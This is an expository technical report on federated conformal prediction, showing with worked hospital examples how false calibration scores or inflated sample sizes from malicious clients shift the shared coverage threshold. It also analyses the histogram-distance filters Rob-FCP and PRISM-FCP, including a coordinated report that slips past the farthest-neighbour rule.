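# Byzantine-robust federated conformal prediction: keeping coverage when some clients report false calibration scores

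## Conformal prediction with calibration data spread over many clients

Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a set of possible answers that contains the true answer with a probability the user chooses in advance, such as 90%. Federated conformal prediction does the same when the data are held by several parties who will not show them to one another. In the usual example, a group of hospitals trains one diagnostic model together and agrees on one rule for how many candidate diagnoses to list for each patient. Each hospital keeps its patient records to itself and sends a central server only a summary of how well the model did on them. The server has to take these summaries largely on trust, and if one hospital reports false figures, the rule changes for the other hospitals' patients too. In *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction*, Kang, Lin and colleagues (2024)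 describe their method as the first robust one for this setting. They consider a hospital whose medical data are wrong or even fabricated, through negligence or on purpose.

### Split conformal prediction

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction. It needs a trained model and calibration data, which are labelled examples that the model never saw in training. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain it in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* using an image classifier and about 500 calibration images. The procedure is the same for a diagnostic model.

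Conformal prediction starts from a score that measures how badly a candidate answer fits the model's prediction. For a classifier, a common choice is one minus the probability that the model gives to the answer. For a model that predicts a quantity, the score is usually the distance between the predicted value and the candidate value. The literature calls this number a nonconformity score, or sometimes a conformity score. Some authors flip the sign so that a higher score means a better fit, and readers then have to swap "high" and "low" before comparing results.

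The user then computes the score of the true answer for each of the n calibration examples. The threshold is the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest of these scores, where α is the tolerated rate of misses and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For a new case, the prediction set contains every answer that scores at or below the threshold. Its coverage is the probability that it contains the true answer, and the target is 1 − α.

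Suppose ten calibration patients have scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.19, 0.23, 0.31, 0.38, 0.47, 0.62 and 0.85, and the hospital wants 80% coverage. The rank is ⌈0.8 × 11⌉ = ⌈8.8⌉ = 9, so the threshold is the ninth smallest score, 0.62. For a new patient, the model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.42, bronchitis 0.40, heart failure 0.16 and tuberculosis 0.02. Their scores are 0.58, 0.60, 0.84 and 0.98, so the prediction set contains pneumonia and bronchitis. At 90% coverage the rank is ⌈9.9⌉ = 10, the threshold rises to 0.85, and heart failure enters the set. At 95% the rank is 11, but there are only ten scores. *One-Shot Federated Conformal Prediction* (Humbert, Le Bars et al., 2023) sets the threshold to infinity in that case, which gives a valid but uninformative set of all four diagnoses. A finite threshold at 95% requires at least 19 calibration scores.

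The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the calibration examples and the new example does not depend on their order. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, but Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the method does not require independence. Under exchangeability, the new patient's score is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the joint ranking. It is at or below the ninth smallest calibration score exactly when it takes one of the first nine places, which has probability 9/11, or 81.8%. For general n the probability is ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉/(n + 1), which lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Ties between scores can only raise this probability, so the lower bound still holds when there are ties, but the upper bound can fail.

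This argument holds even for a bad model, which keeps its 90% coverage but produces larger sets. Set size is therefore informative, and Lu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Conformal Predictors for Distributed Uncertainty Quantification*, used it to decide which photographs of skin lesions a model should leave to someone else. The model was right 53% of the time across all photographs, 77% on the half with the smallest sets, and 90% on the 30% with the smallest sets. This use of set size is a heuristic without a guarantee, but it shows that a corrupted threshold would mislead doctors about which predictions to rely on as well as about coverage.

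The 90% is marginal coverage, meaning that it averages over the draw of the calibration data as well as over new patients. A particular batch of ten scores may produce a threshold with coverage well below 90%. Humbert and colleagues recall a constructed case in which the sets always miss for a fraction α of calibration datasets and never miss for the rest, so the average coverage is exactly 1 − α.

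False reports matter so much here because the threshold is a single entry in a sorted list of scores, and the ranking argument assumes that every score in that list comes from a real case in the same population as the new one. There is no reason to expect an invented score to be exchangeable with the others.

### Clients with different patients

A hospital with few labelled cases can benefit from pooling them with those of other hospitals. With 30 scores and a 90% target, its coverage can exceed the target by up to 1/31, about three percentage points, which makes its lists of diagnoses longer than necessary. Twenty such hospitals with identical patient populations could together reduce that maximum excess to 1/601. Humbert and colleagues compared the two situations for 5 and 20 clients with 10 to 100 scores each, and the upper bound on coverage was well above the pool's when a client worked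 alone.

Patient populations differ, however, and a threshold that ignores this can give too little coverage. Lu and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, with 20 clients holding different classes. When they computed the threshold on one client's data alone, the prediction sets reached their target coverage on that client's test images but fell short on the images of all clients together.

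Federated conformal prediction (FCP), the method of Lu and colleagues, replaces exchangeability with a weaker condition they call partial exchangeability. There are K clients, and client k holds n_k scores from its own distribution, for a total of N scores. The new case comes from client k's population with some probability λ_k, and when it does, its score is exchangeable with client k's scores. The condition does not restrict how the clients relate to one another, so their distributions may differ and their data may be dependent, for example when some patients attend more than one hospital.

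The theorem also fixes the weights, λ_k = (n_k + 1)/(N + K), so a client counts roughly in proportion to the number of scores it holds. The server pools all N scores and takes the ⌈(1 − α)(N + K)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. Lu and colleagues write "largest" at this point, and Kang and colleagues repeat the word, but the proof works with the number of scores at or below the threshold, so smallest is what they must mean. The result is

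1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + K/(N + K).

To see why coverage is at least 1 − α, let r = ⌈(1 − α)(N + K)⌉ and imagine that each client has one more, unobserved score, the score the new case would have if it came from that client. Take the r-th smallest of the resulting N + K scores as a cutoff, and let M_k be the number of client k's n_k + 1 scores at or below it. Client k's unobserved score is equally likely to be any of these n_k + 1 scores, so it lies at or below the cutoff with probability M_k/(n_k + 1). The new case comes from client k with probability (n_k + 1)/(N + K). Multiplying these probabilities gives M_k/(N + K), and summing over clients gives r/(N + K), which is at least 1 − α. The real threshold is the r-th smallest of only the N observed scores. Removing scores from a list can't lower its r-th smallest, so the real coverage is at least as high.

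This argument differs slightly from the published proof. Lu and colleagues fix the sorted values of all N + K scores and then treat the number of each client's scores below the real threshold as fixed too. That number can still vary, because the real threshold depends on which scores are unobserved. Using the larger list first repairs this step, and the theorem still holds. Its upper bound requires distinct scores, as it does for a single dataset, but Lu and colleagues do not state that condition.

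With 20 hospitals of 100 scores each, N is 2,000, the rank at a 90% target is 1,818, and coverage lies between 90% and 91%. With nine scores per hospital, the rank equals N, so the threshold is the largest score in the pool and the upper bound reaches 100%. With fewer than nine, there is no finite threshold. The looseness of the bound depends on the average number of scores per client, N/K, so a federation of a thousand clinics with a handful of cases each gains much less from pooling than one would expect from its total number of cases.

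When clients are allowed to differ, the guarantee covers only their mixture. Suppose a large hospital has 899 scores, a small one has 99, and every score at the small hospital exceeds every score at the large one. At a 90% target the rank is 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, so the threshold is the lowest score of the small hospital. The sets then contain the right diagnosis for every patient at the large hospital but for only about one in a hundred at the small one. The weighted average is 90.1%, which is within the bound. *Multi-Agent Conformal Prediction with Personalized Statistical Validity* (2026) makes the same criticism of the field in general, noting that some federated methods assume similar clients and others typically guarantee coverage only on average. In *Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee*, Wen, Simeone and Xing (2026) propose coverage for groups that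 the user specifies beforehand, which may be clients or may cut across them.

If the true weight λ_k may be smaller than the assumed value by a fraction of up to δ, Lu and colleagues raise the rank to ⌈(1 − α)(N + K)/(1 − δ)⌉. For the 20 hospitals, δ = 0.05 raises it from 1,818 to 1,914 out of 2,000, about the 96th percentile. Even modest uncertainty about the weights therefore makes the prediction sets considerably less precise.

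In Lu and colleagues' experiments, coverage stayed at its target when clients had very different data, but the prediction sets grew. They divided CIFAR-10, a benchmark with ten image classes, among five clients with two classes each. At a 90% coverage target, the sets averaged 3.8 labels when the clients trained the model with FedAvg, the standard method of averaging their separate models, and 1.1 when the model was trained centrally. TCT, a training method designed for uneven data, reduced the federated average to 1.3, which suggests that the weaker model caused most of the increase and calibration caused little of it.

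### Summaries in place of raw scores

So far we have assumed that the server can rank all N scores. Humbert and colleagues call this impractical in a federation because of privacy and the amount of communication required. Clients therefore send a sketch, a compact summary from which the server can estimate the quantiles of the pooled data. Humbert and colleagues use the most compact summary, in which each client sends a single quantile and the server takes a quantile of those.

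Lu and colleagues use T-Digest, a mergeable sketch, which means the server can combine all the clients' sketches into one sketch of the pooled scores. Its error at the q-th quantile scales with q(1 − q), so it is most accurate near the ends of the range, and conformal thresholds usually lie near the upper end. They compared it with two alternatives on Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of skin photographs with 114 conditions. Averaging the clients' own quantiles gave a biased threshold and the wrong coverage. DDSketch, another mergeable sketch, was inaccurate at high confidence levels. Only T-Digest closely matched the threshold computed on the pooled scores.

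The other common summary is the histogram, which Kang and colleagues use. The parties agree on H bins that cover the range of possible scores, and each client sends a list of H numbers, the share of its scores in each bin. With five equal bins from 0 to 1, the ten scores of the earlier example become 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The server multiplies each client's shares by n_k, adds them up bin by bin, and counts up from the lowest bin until it reaches the required rank. For rank 9 in the example, it stops in the fourth bin, so the threshold lies between 0.6 and 0.8, but the server cannot determine that it is 0.62. Using the upper edge, 0.8, can only make the prediction sets larger, so the coverage guarantee still holds.

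A histogram reveals less than the raw scores, but Lari, Arablouei and Werner (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing*, warn that it gives no formal privacy guarantee, because the share of scores in each bin still reveals something about how well the model performs on a client's data. A formal guarantee would require a further step, such as adding random noise to the counts, which reduces accuracy.

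The sketching error ε measures how far the estimated threshold can be from the right place in the ranking, as a fraction of N. An estimate that is off by at most εN places changes the bound of Lu and colleagues to

1 − α − (εN + 1)/(N + K) ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + (εN + K)/(N + K).

For the 20 hospitals with 100 scores each, a rank error of 1% widens the coverage range from 90–91% to roughly 89–92%, so its lower end falls below the target, unlike with exact ranks. For a histogram, ε is at worst the share of pooled scores in the bin where the threshold falls, so coarser bins mean a larger error. Finer sketches require more communication. With one algorithm that Lu and colleagues discuss, the clients together send on the order of K/ε bits.

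### Clients that may report anything

All of this error comes from rounding true scores. A different problem arises when a summary does not describe any real scores. In distributed computing, a Byzantine participant is one that may behave arbitrarily. In federated conformal prediction, this report calls a client Byzantine, or malicious, if it may send the server any summary at all, whatever the cause. The definition covers a saboteur, a hospital with a faulty export script and a client whose systems an intruder controls, because their histograms may look the same. An honest client sends its true scores or a correct summary of them. With b malicious and h honest clients, K = b + h.

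The definition allows malicious clients to use any strategy, including coordinating with each other and sending values that are not extreme. Reports that are too low lower the threshold, so the prediction sets miss the truth too often, while reports that are too high raise it until the sets are too large to be useful. Lari and colleagues consider undercoverage the more dangerous failure, because the intervals look precise while the errors go unnoticed.

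No method can protect the threshold against such clients without assumptions about the rest of the system. In the usual model, the server is honest, meaning that it follows the procedure and does not alter what it receives. Clients may still worry about what the server could learn from their reports, and the sketches partly address this concern.

Kang and colleagues assume that honest clients outnumber Byzantine ones (b < h, or equivalently b < K/2), the usual limit in work on Byzantine failures. If half the clients or more could collude, they could submit a consistent set of false histograms that looks at least as much like the normal population as the true ones do. A server with no data of its own would then have no reason to prefer either group. The limit is on the number of clients, but the threshold depends on the pooled scores, and a minority of large clients may hold most of them.

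The usual model therefore also assumes that the server knows every n_k and that clients can't change it during calibration. Otherwise the attack would be easy. If 19 of 20 hospitals held 100 scores each and the last claimed 2,000, that one hospital would control more than half the pool. Kang and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that the server already knows the sample sizes from training the model. That is reasonable if someone has checked the sizes, but if the server only recorded what each client declared, a client that lied about its size during training would keep its inflated weight in calibration.

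Many methods also assume that the number of malicious clients, b, is known. Lari and colleagues assume that the server knows b, but note that an upper bound or an estimate can be used instead. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a real server rarely knows b and provide a way to estimate it. They also assume that the clients have trained the model properly and that malicious clients misbehave only during calibration, whereas Lari and colleagues allow the same clients to tamper with training too.

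Kang and colleagues define the test distribution as a mixture over all K clients, including the dishonest ones, so the prediction sets must serve the same population even when a client turns malicious. If a hospital sends false scores, for example, its patients still count towards coverage, although the server has none of their true scores.

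## How false reports move the shared threshold

The threshold is the score at a fixed rank in the sorted list of pooled scores, so a client can move it without knowing what anyone else reported. Lowering reports are false scores that push the threshold down. They fill places at the bottom of the list, so the required rank lands on a lower honest score. Raising reports are false scores that push the threshold up. They sit at the top of the list and fill no places below the threshold, so the rank lands on a higher honest score or goes past all the honest scores.

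### Counting places in the list

The earlier example has 20 hospitals with 100 scores each and a 90% target, and the threshold is the 1,818th smallest of the 2,000 scores. If two hospitals report only the lowest possible score, their 200 scores fill the first 200 places, and the threshold becomes the 1,618th smallest of the 1,800 honest scores. If all the hospitals treat the same kind of patient, a new patient's score is at or below this threshold with probability 1,618/1,801, or 89.8%, compared with 90.9% when every hospital is honest. If the two hospitals report only the highest possible score instead, the honest scores fill the first 1,800 places and the 1,818th place falls among the false scores. The threshold is then the highest possible score, and every answer enters the prediction set.

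No other choice of false scores can push the threshold lower. At least 1,818 scores in the pool lie at or below the threshold, and at most 200 of them are false, so at least 1,618 are honest. This lower limit holds even if the two hospitals coordinate and know every score the others sent. The same reasoning would limit the threshold to at most the 1,818th smallest honest score, but there are only 1,800 honest scores, so here it gives no upper limit.

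In a large pool only the shares matter. Let m be the share of the pooled scores that comes from malicious clients. A share 1 − α of the pool lies at or below the threshold. If the malicious clients report the lowest score, they take up m of this, which leaves 1 − α − m for honest scores. Honest scores make up 1 − m of the pool, so the coverage for honest patients is

(1 − α − m)/(1 − m) = 1 − α/(1 − m), as long as m is below 1 − α.

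If the malicious clients report the highest score, honest scores take up the whole share 1 − α, and coverage is

(1 − α)/(1 − m), as long as m is below α.

At m = α, the second expression reaches 100% and the threshold is the highest honest score. If m is larger, the threshold is a false score. For the two hospitals, m is 0.1 and the lowering formula gives 88.9%, slightly below the exact 89.8%. They differ because the exact rank is 90% of N + K rather than N, and the gap shrinks as the hospitals hold more scores.

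The table gives the results for a 90% target. The width columns compare the prediction interval's width with that from an honest pool, for a regression model with normally distributed errors.

| False share m | Coverage, lowest reports | Interval width, lowest reports | Coverage, highest reports | Interval width, highest reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 89.5% | −1.5% | 94.7% | +18% |
| 0.1 | 88.9% | −3% | 100% | no limit |
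| 0.2 | 87.5% | −7% | 100% | no limit |
| 0.4 | 83.3% | −16% | 100% | no limit |

The lowering formula also appears in work on corrupted calibration data outside federated settings. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) shows that if a fraction ε of the data is corrupt, split conformal prediction misses the true value with probability at most α/(1 − ε). *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (Clarkson, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the loss of coverage is at most ε times the difference between the share of false scores at or below the threshold and the share of honest scores there. If every false score lies below the threshold, solving this bound for the coverage gives the same formula. The paper also gives a simpler bound that replaces this difference with the largest gap between the two score distributions. That gap can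 be as large as 1, so at ε = 0.4 and α = 0.1 the simpler bound guarantees only 50% coverage, while the true worst case is 83.3%.

Both works assume that each calibration example is drawn independently from a mixture of good and bad data. In a federation, whole clients report false scores, and they may coordinate. The counting argument does not require the false scores to be random, so the formulas still apply.

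### A limit on lowering, but none on raising

If malicious clients hold less than half the pool, reporting falsely low scores can at most double the miss rate, so at a 90% target, coverage for honest patients stays above 80% even without a defence. Malicious clients would need a share of 1 − α, or 90% of the pool, to bring coverage down to zero. By reporting falsely high scores, they can push the threshold as high as they like with a share of only α, or 10%.

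Zhang, Zhang and He (2026), in *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination*, prove this asymmetry for regression intervals. They derive the largest change in interval length that any distribution of false scores can cause. The intervals can shrink only by a limited amount, but they can grow without bound as the false share approaches α, which makes α the exact breakdown point. With normally distributed errors and a false share of 9%, false scores can make the interval up to 55% wider than the honest one, but at most 3% narrower.

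The shape of the score distribution explains the difference below the breakdown point. High scores are rare, so neighbouring scores near the top of the list are far apart, and a shift of a few places moves the threshold a long way. Zhang and colleagues bound the threshold's shift by m(1 − α)/((1 − m)r), where r is the lowest density of honest scores around the threshold, so halving r doubles the bound.

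A stricter coverage target reduces the damage from false reports that lower the threshold, but it makes the threshold easier to raise. At a 99% target, a 40% share of falsely low scores increases the miss rate from 1% to 1.7%, but a client needs only about 1% of the pool to control the threshold by reporting high scores. For the 20 hospitals, one false score among 2,000 is enough, because the rank at 99% is ⌈0.99 × 2,020⌉ = 2,000, which is the largest score in the pool. Setting the target higher than necessary, to compensate for reports that lower the threshold, has the same drawback.

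Malicious clients do not need to report extreme values. Zhang and colleagues show that when m is below α, any false score above the worst-case threshold has the same effect as an enormous one, because only its rank affects the threshold. Malicious clients can also set the threshold to any value between the lowest and highest they could reach, by all reporting that value. If they supply 40% of a large pool, they can choose any value from the 83rd percentile of the honest scores upwards.

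### What happened in undefended federations

The two main papers use the same names for opposite attacks. In Kang and colleagues' paper, a "coverage attack" lowers the threshold, which reduces coverage, and an "efficiency attack" raises it, which makes the prediction sets larger. In Lari and colleagues' paper, a "coverage attack" uses very high scores to raise the threshold, which makes the intervals too wide, and an "efficiency attack" uses scores near zero to lower it, which makes them too narrow.

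Kang and colleagues describe their coverage attack as reporting the largest scores, such as 1. But elsewhere they define the score as one minus the probability of the answer, and under that definition reports of 1 would raise the threshold and increase coverage. The coverage they measured fell, so their description of the attack must use the opposite sign convention, in which a high score means a good fit.

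Kang and colleagues tested FCP, the undefended method of Lu and colleagues, with 40% malicious clients on five classification datasets. These include MNIST (handwritten digits), Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), SHHS (recordings of brain activity during sleep, from the Sleep Heart Health Study) and PathMNIST (images of stained tissue). The clients held different mixes of classes, and the coverage target was 90%. Each cell below gives the coverage and the average number of labels in a set.

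| Dataset | No malicious clients | Lowering reports | Raising reports | Noisy reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.2% / 1.8 | 80.5% / 1.3 | 100% / 10 | 94.1% / 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.8% / 2.3 | 82.9% / 1.8 | 100% / 10 | 97.0% / 3.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 89.9% / 42.4 | 82.5% / 27.8 | 100% / 200 | 94.2% / 61.5 |
| SHHS | 89.7% / 1.4 | 83.5% / 1.1 | 100% / 6 | 93.7% / 1.6 |
| PathMNIST | 90.1% / 1.4 | 83.7% / 1.1 | 100% / 9 | 100% / 6.9 |

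If the malicious clients hold 40% of the scores, the formulas give 83.3% coverage when false reports lower the threshold and 100% when they raise it. In the experiments, coverage with a lowered threshold was between 80.5% and 83.7%, mostly a little below the formula's value. With a raised threshold, coverage was 100% on every dataset and every set contained all the labels. The full sets on SHHS have six labels, although Kang and colleagues list only five sleep stages.

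Differences between clients probably explain part of this gap. The formula assumes that the honest scores represent the patients on whom the threshold is tested, but those patients also include the malicious clients' patients. When Kang and colleagues gave all clients the same mix of classes, coverage was between 83.0% and 84.0% on the five datasets. With the most uneven split they tried, coverage on MNIST fell to 78.0%. Chance also plays a role. They report the table's MNIST experiment a second time with identical settings, and there coverage was 83.3% instead of 80.5%.

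The formula is also close to the measured coverage when fewer clients are malicious. With uneven data and 10% malicious clients, false reports that lower the threshold gave coverage between 88.7% and 89.2%, and the formula predicts 88.9%. With 20% malicious clients, coverage was between 85.7% and 87.6%, and the formula predicts 87.5%. The loss at 10% is about one percentage point, although Kang and colleagues, who report these results, write that even a small portion of malicious clients degrades coverage severely.

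False reports that raise the threshold were already effective when 10% of clients were malicious. Coverage was at least 99.6%. Prediction sets were fullest on SHHS, averaging 5.98 of six labels, and least full on PathMNIST, averaging 5.1 of nine. With 20% malicious clients, the formula predicts full sets on every dataset, but the sets still averaged 7.4 of nine labels on PathMNIST and 9.1 of ten on MNIST. They were full on all five datasets only at 30%. Kang and colleagues do not explain why the sets filled later than predicted, but the malicious clients' share of the scores may have differed from their share of the clients.

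Lari and colleagues ran similar tests on regression, with 20 malicious clients out of 100. They used synthetic data and a dataset of superconducting materials, where the model predicts the critical temperature. When the malicious clients reported scores that were too low, coverage without a defense was 87.5% on both datasets, exactly the value the formula gives. When they reported scores that were too high, coverage was 100%, and the intervals for the critical temperature were 365 kelvin wide on average, compared with 74 kelvin after a filter removed the malicious clients. Regression scores have no natural maximum, so the width depends on how large a number the malicious clients send. In the synthetic test they sent ten times the honest average, and the intervals became almost four times as wide.

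### Noise and honest mistakes

Kang and colleagues also let malicious clients add random noise with mean zero to their true scores, and coverage rose above 90% on all five datasets. The upward and downward errors don't cancel because the threshold sits near the top of the score distribution. Suppose that nine in ten honest scores are near 0.1 and the rest are just above a threshold of 0.6. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, about 16% of the low scores end up above 0.6, while about half of the high scores fall below it. Now 19% of the noisy scores are above the old threshold instead of 10%, so the threshold has to rise, which makes noise a weaker version of reporting inflated scores.

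The size of the effect in these experiments is uncertain. Kang and colleagues give the standard deviation of the noise as 0.5 in the main text, but in the appendix 0.5 is the variance, which would make the standard deviation 0.71. They also report conflicting PathMNIST results for the undefended method with 30% malicious clients and uneven data. One table gives 100% coverage and 6.3 labels, and another gives 91.0% and 1.4 labels. The second table comes from experiments where the server did not know how many clients were malicious, but this should not affect the undefended method, which does not use that number.

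Clarkson and colleagues fitted a linear regression to data with normally distributed errors, where the errors in 20% of the calibration examples had a different standard deviation. Coverage on clean test points was above 90% when the corrupt errors were more spread out than the clean ones, and below 90% when they were less spread out. They also proved that, for any share of corrupt data, coverage never drops below the target if the corrupt scores tend to be higher than the clean ones, meaning that at least as large a share of them exceeds any given cutoff. However, the prediction sets may become very large.

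A hospital with careless record-keeping would probably also send reports that raise the threshold. If a patient has the wrong diagnosis on file, the model usually gives that diagnosis a low probability, so its score is high. Clarkson and colleagues tested the effect of 20% label noise on synthetic data with five classes. At a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered between 95.1% and 98.9% of the correct labels, depending on the model and dataset. With a neural network on one dataset, its sets averaged 2.7 labels, while those from a method that corrected for the known noise rate averaged 1.5 and still covered 91.5%. The noise affected the training data and all of the calibration data, so the experiment does not show how one careless hospital among many would change the threshold.

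Wrong labels did not cause total inflation, because they do not always get the highest scores. Zhang and colleagues found something similar on real regression data when they corrupted the calibration set with a shift in the mean, a larger variance, heavy-tailed noise, or a change in the inputs with uneven noise. The intervals were generally wider with more corruption, but over most of the range below the breakdown point they were narrower than with extreme false scores. The formulas describe the worst a malicious client can do, and a faulty client will usually do less damage.

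### False sample sizes

Everything so far depends on m, and the server can calculate m only if it knows how many scores each client really holds. Suppose ten clients hold 100 scores each and one claims to hold 10,000. The pool then appears to contain 10,900 scores, and the lying client controls 92% of them. At a 90% target, the threshold is the 9,819th smallest score. If the client reports the same value for all 10,000 scores, that value becomes the threshold, wherever it lies among the 900 honest scores. The client can therefore bring coverage close to zero by reporting a very low value, or put every possible answer in the prediction sets by reporting a very high one.

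This attack takes almost no effort. With histogram summaries, the client sends only a list of shares and a claimed score count, and the server multiplies them, so the client does not have to invent 10,000 scores. The claim can also be smaller. In this example, claiming 8,190 scores is enough for complete control, and claiming 900 would give the client half the pool and let it lower coverage to about 80%.

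A false sample size does harm even if the scores are true, because the sizes also set the clients' weights in the coverage guarantee. If one hospital claimed 10,000 scores, the guarantee would apply to a population in which 92% of patients come from that hospital, and the threshold would suit those patients. The other nine hospitals would have little influence on the threshold, although they hold nine-tenths of the real scores.

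A server that cannot verify the sizes could count every client equally, or cap the number of scores it accepts from each client, but then large hospitals would have too little weight. Verifying sizes prevents a client from taking complete control of the threshold, but it does not prevent the client from reporting scores that are too high. With its true 100 scores, the lying client holds 10% of a pool of 1,000, and the threshold is the 909th smallest score. Only 900 scores are honest, so if the client reports 100 scores above all of them, the threshold is one of its own scores, and it can push the threshold as high as it likes.

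### Who bears the cost

False reports that lower the threshold harm patients whose true diagnosis drops off the list. With 40% false scores and a 90% coverage target, about 1,670 of every 10,000 patients get a list without the right diagnosis, instead of 1,000. The problem isn't visible in the lists, which become shorter, as they would if the model had improved. In Kang and colleagues' sleep data, the average list shrank from 1.35 labels to 1.10. A clinic that asked a specialist to review every recording with more than one candidate stage would therefore send fewer for review, even though more of its answers were wrong.

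Someone has to compare the lists with confirmed diagnoses to discover the shortfall in coverage. When 40% of the scores are false, the shortfall reaches two standard errors after about 80 confirmed cases. When 10% are false, the shortfall is only 1.1 percentage points, and it takes about 2,900 cases to reach two standard errors.

The average can also hide which patients lose coverage. Suppose a small clinic treats a tenth of the honest clients' patients, and all of its scores are higher than everyone else's. At a 95% target, an honest threshold covers all the other patients and half of the clinic's. If 40% of the pooled scores are false and at the bottom of the list, average coverage drops only to 91.7%, but the clinic's coverage falls from 50% to 17%. Its patients lose coverage first because they have the highest scores.

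False reports that raise the threshold harm everyone who relies on the prediction sets. If each patient's set contains every possible diagnosis, coverage is perfect but the set is useless. Doctors can no longer use set size to separate easy cases from difficult ones, and those who follow the sets will order tests for diseases to which the model assigns very low probability. But this failure is easy to see, so a hospital can stop using the tool.

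To avoid attention, malicious clients can stop short of that point. If they hold 20% of the pool and all report a value at the 97th percentile of the honest scores, the threshold would be exactly that value. Coverage would be 97%, and with normally distributed errors the intervals would be about a third wider than necessary. Users could easily mistake the extra width for an ordinary weakness of the model.

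## Finding dishonest clients by comparing their score histograms

The server cannot check a client's scores against the patients they came from, but it can compare the clients with one another. If honest clients apply the same model to similar patients, their scores should fall into the histogram bins in similar proportions, and a client must report different proportions to move the threshold. Rob-FCP, a method by Kang and colleagues, therefore discards the clients whose histogram summaries differ most from the others and computes the threshold from the rest.

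### The steps of Rob-FCP

Besides the reports, the server needs the number of honest clients, h, which it either knows or estimates. It then proceeds as follows.

1. Each client k counts its scores in H fixed bins and sends v_k, the list of H shares.
2. The server computes the distance between every two lists. Kang and colleagues use the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between matching bins.
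3. For each client, the server finds the h − 1 other clients at the smallest distances and averages those distances. This average is the client's suspicion score.
4. The server keeps the h clients with the lowest suspicion scores and discards the other b.
5. It adds up the histograms it has kept, weighted by the number of scores behind each, and reads off the threshold as an undefended server would.

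Because the server always discards exactly b clients, every malicious client it keeps also costs it an honest one.

Suppose ten hospitals hold 200 scores each and use four equal-width bins from 0 to 1. Six are honest and report the histogram (0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05). The other four want to raise the threshold and report (0, 0, 0, 1). Any two honest hospitals have histograms at distance 0, and so do any two dishonest ones. The distance between an honest hospital's histogram and a dishonest one's is √(0.5² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.95²) ≈ 1.12.

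With h = 6, the server averages five distances per hospital. An honest hospital's five nearest neighbours are the other honest ones, all at distance 0, so its suspicion score is 0. A dishonest hospital has only three others like it at distance 0, so two of its five neighbours must be honest, and its suspicion score is (0 + 0 + 0 + 1.12 + 1.12)/5 = 0.45. The server discards the four dishonest hospitals and keeps 1,200 calibration scores. At a 90% target, the rank is ⌈0.9 × 1,206⌉ = 1,086. The first two bins hold 960 scores and the first three hold 1,140, so the threshold is the third bin's upper edge, 0.75. Without the filter, the rank would be 1,809 out of 2,000. Since 1,140 scores are below the top bin, the threshold would rise to 1 and the prediction set would include every answer.

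The result depends on how many neighbours the server averages over. If it used only the three nearest, the four liars, who can copy each other exactly, would each score 0. Two honest hospitals with 200 scores each differ by about 0.08 through chance alone, so the liars would look less suspicious and the server would keep all four.

With b malicious and h honest clients, the average must include at least b neighbours to guarantee that a malicious client is compared with an honest one, since there are only b − 1 other malicious clients. It must include at most h − 1 neighbours, since an honest client has only h − 1 other honest clients and any further neighbours would be malicious. Both conditions can hold only if b ≤ h − 1, meaning that honest clients outnumber malicious ones. With h − 1 neighbours, at least h − b of the neighbours in a malicious client's average are honest.

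### Nearest or farthest neighbours

Lari and colleagues use a different suspicion score in PRISM-FCP, which combines a calibration filter with protection for the model's training. They add up a client's distances to its h − 1 farthest neighbours and discard the b clients with the largest sums. They attribute this rule to Rob-FCP, but the published Rob-FCP algorithm uses the nearest neighbours. The conference version of their work, *Partial Model Sharing Improves Byzantine Resilience in Federated Conformal Prediction* (Lari, Arablouei and Werner, 2026), also uses the nearest neighbours.

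In the example, both rules find the liars. A liar's five farthest neighbours are all honest, each about 1.12 away, so its sum is 5.62. An honest hospital's five farthest neighbours are the four liars and one honest hospital, so its sum is 4.50. The two sums are close because the liars also raise the honest hospitals' sums.

Dishonest clients can exploit this by coordinating. Suppose three of them still report (0, 0, 0, 1), but the fourth reports a histogram exactly halfway between theirs and the honest one, (0.25, 0.15, 0.075, 0.525). This histogram is at distance 0.56 from every other client's. The table shows the suspicion scores under both rules.

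| Reports and rule | Honest hospital | Liar at (0, 0, 0, 1) | Liar halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four identical liars, average of 5 nearest | 0 | 0.45 | – |
| Four identical liars, sum of 5 farthest | 4.50 | 5.62 | – |
| One liar halfway, average of 5 nearest | 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| One liar halfway, sum of 5 farthest | 3.94 | 5.62 | 2.81 |

The farthest-neighbour rule ranks the halfway liar as the least suspicious client because the three extreme liars push up the honest hospitals' sums. The server discards the three extreme liars and one honest hospital, leaving six clients with 1,200 scores. Only 1,045 of these scores lie in the first three bins, so the 1,086th falls in the top bin and the threshold rises to 1. The one remaining liar is therefore enough to make the prediction sets useless.

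Under the nearest-neighbour rule, false reports can lower an honest client's suspicion score but cannot raise it, because the client always has h − 1 other honest clients to compare itself with.

The farthest-neighbour rule also needs a larger honest majority. With six honest hospitals and five identical liars, an honest hospital's five farthest neighbours are all liars, and a liar's are all honest. Every client therefore gets 5.62, so the server cannot tell them apart. The nearest-neighbour rule still gives the liars 0.22 and the honest hospitals 0.

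Lari and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their filter removes exactly the malicious clients with high probability. The number of malicious clients must be below h − 1, which excludes the tie. The false histograms must be close to a single vector, which excludes the split attack unless the bound allows for a wide spread. The honest histograms must also be close together relative to their distance from the false ones.

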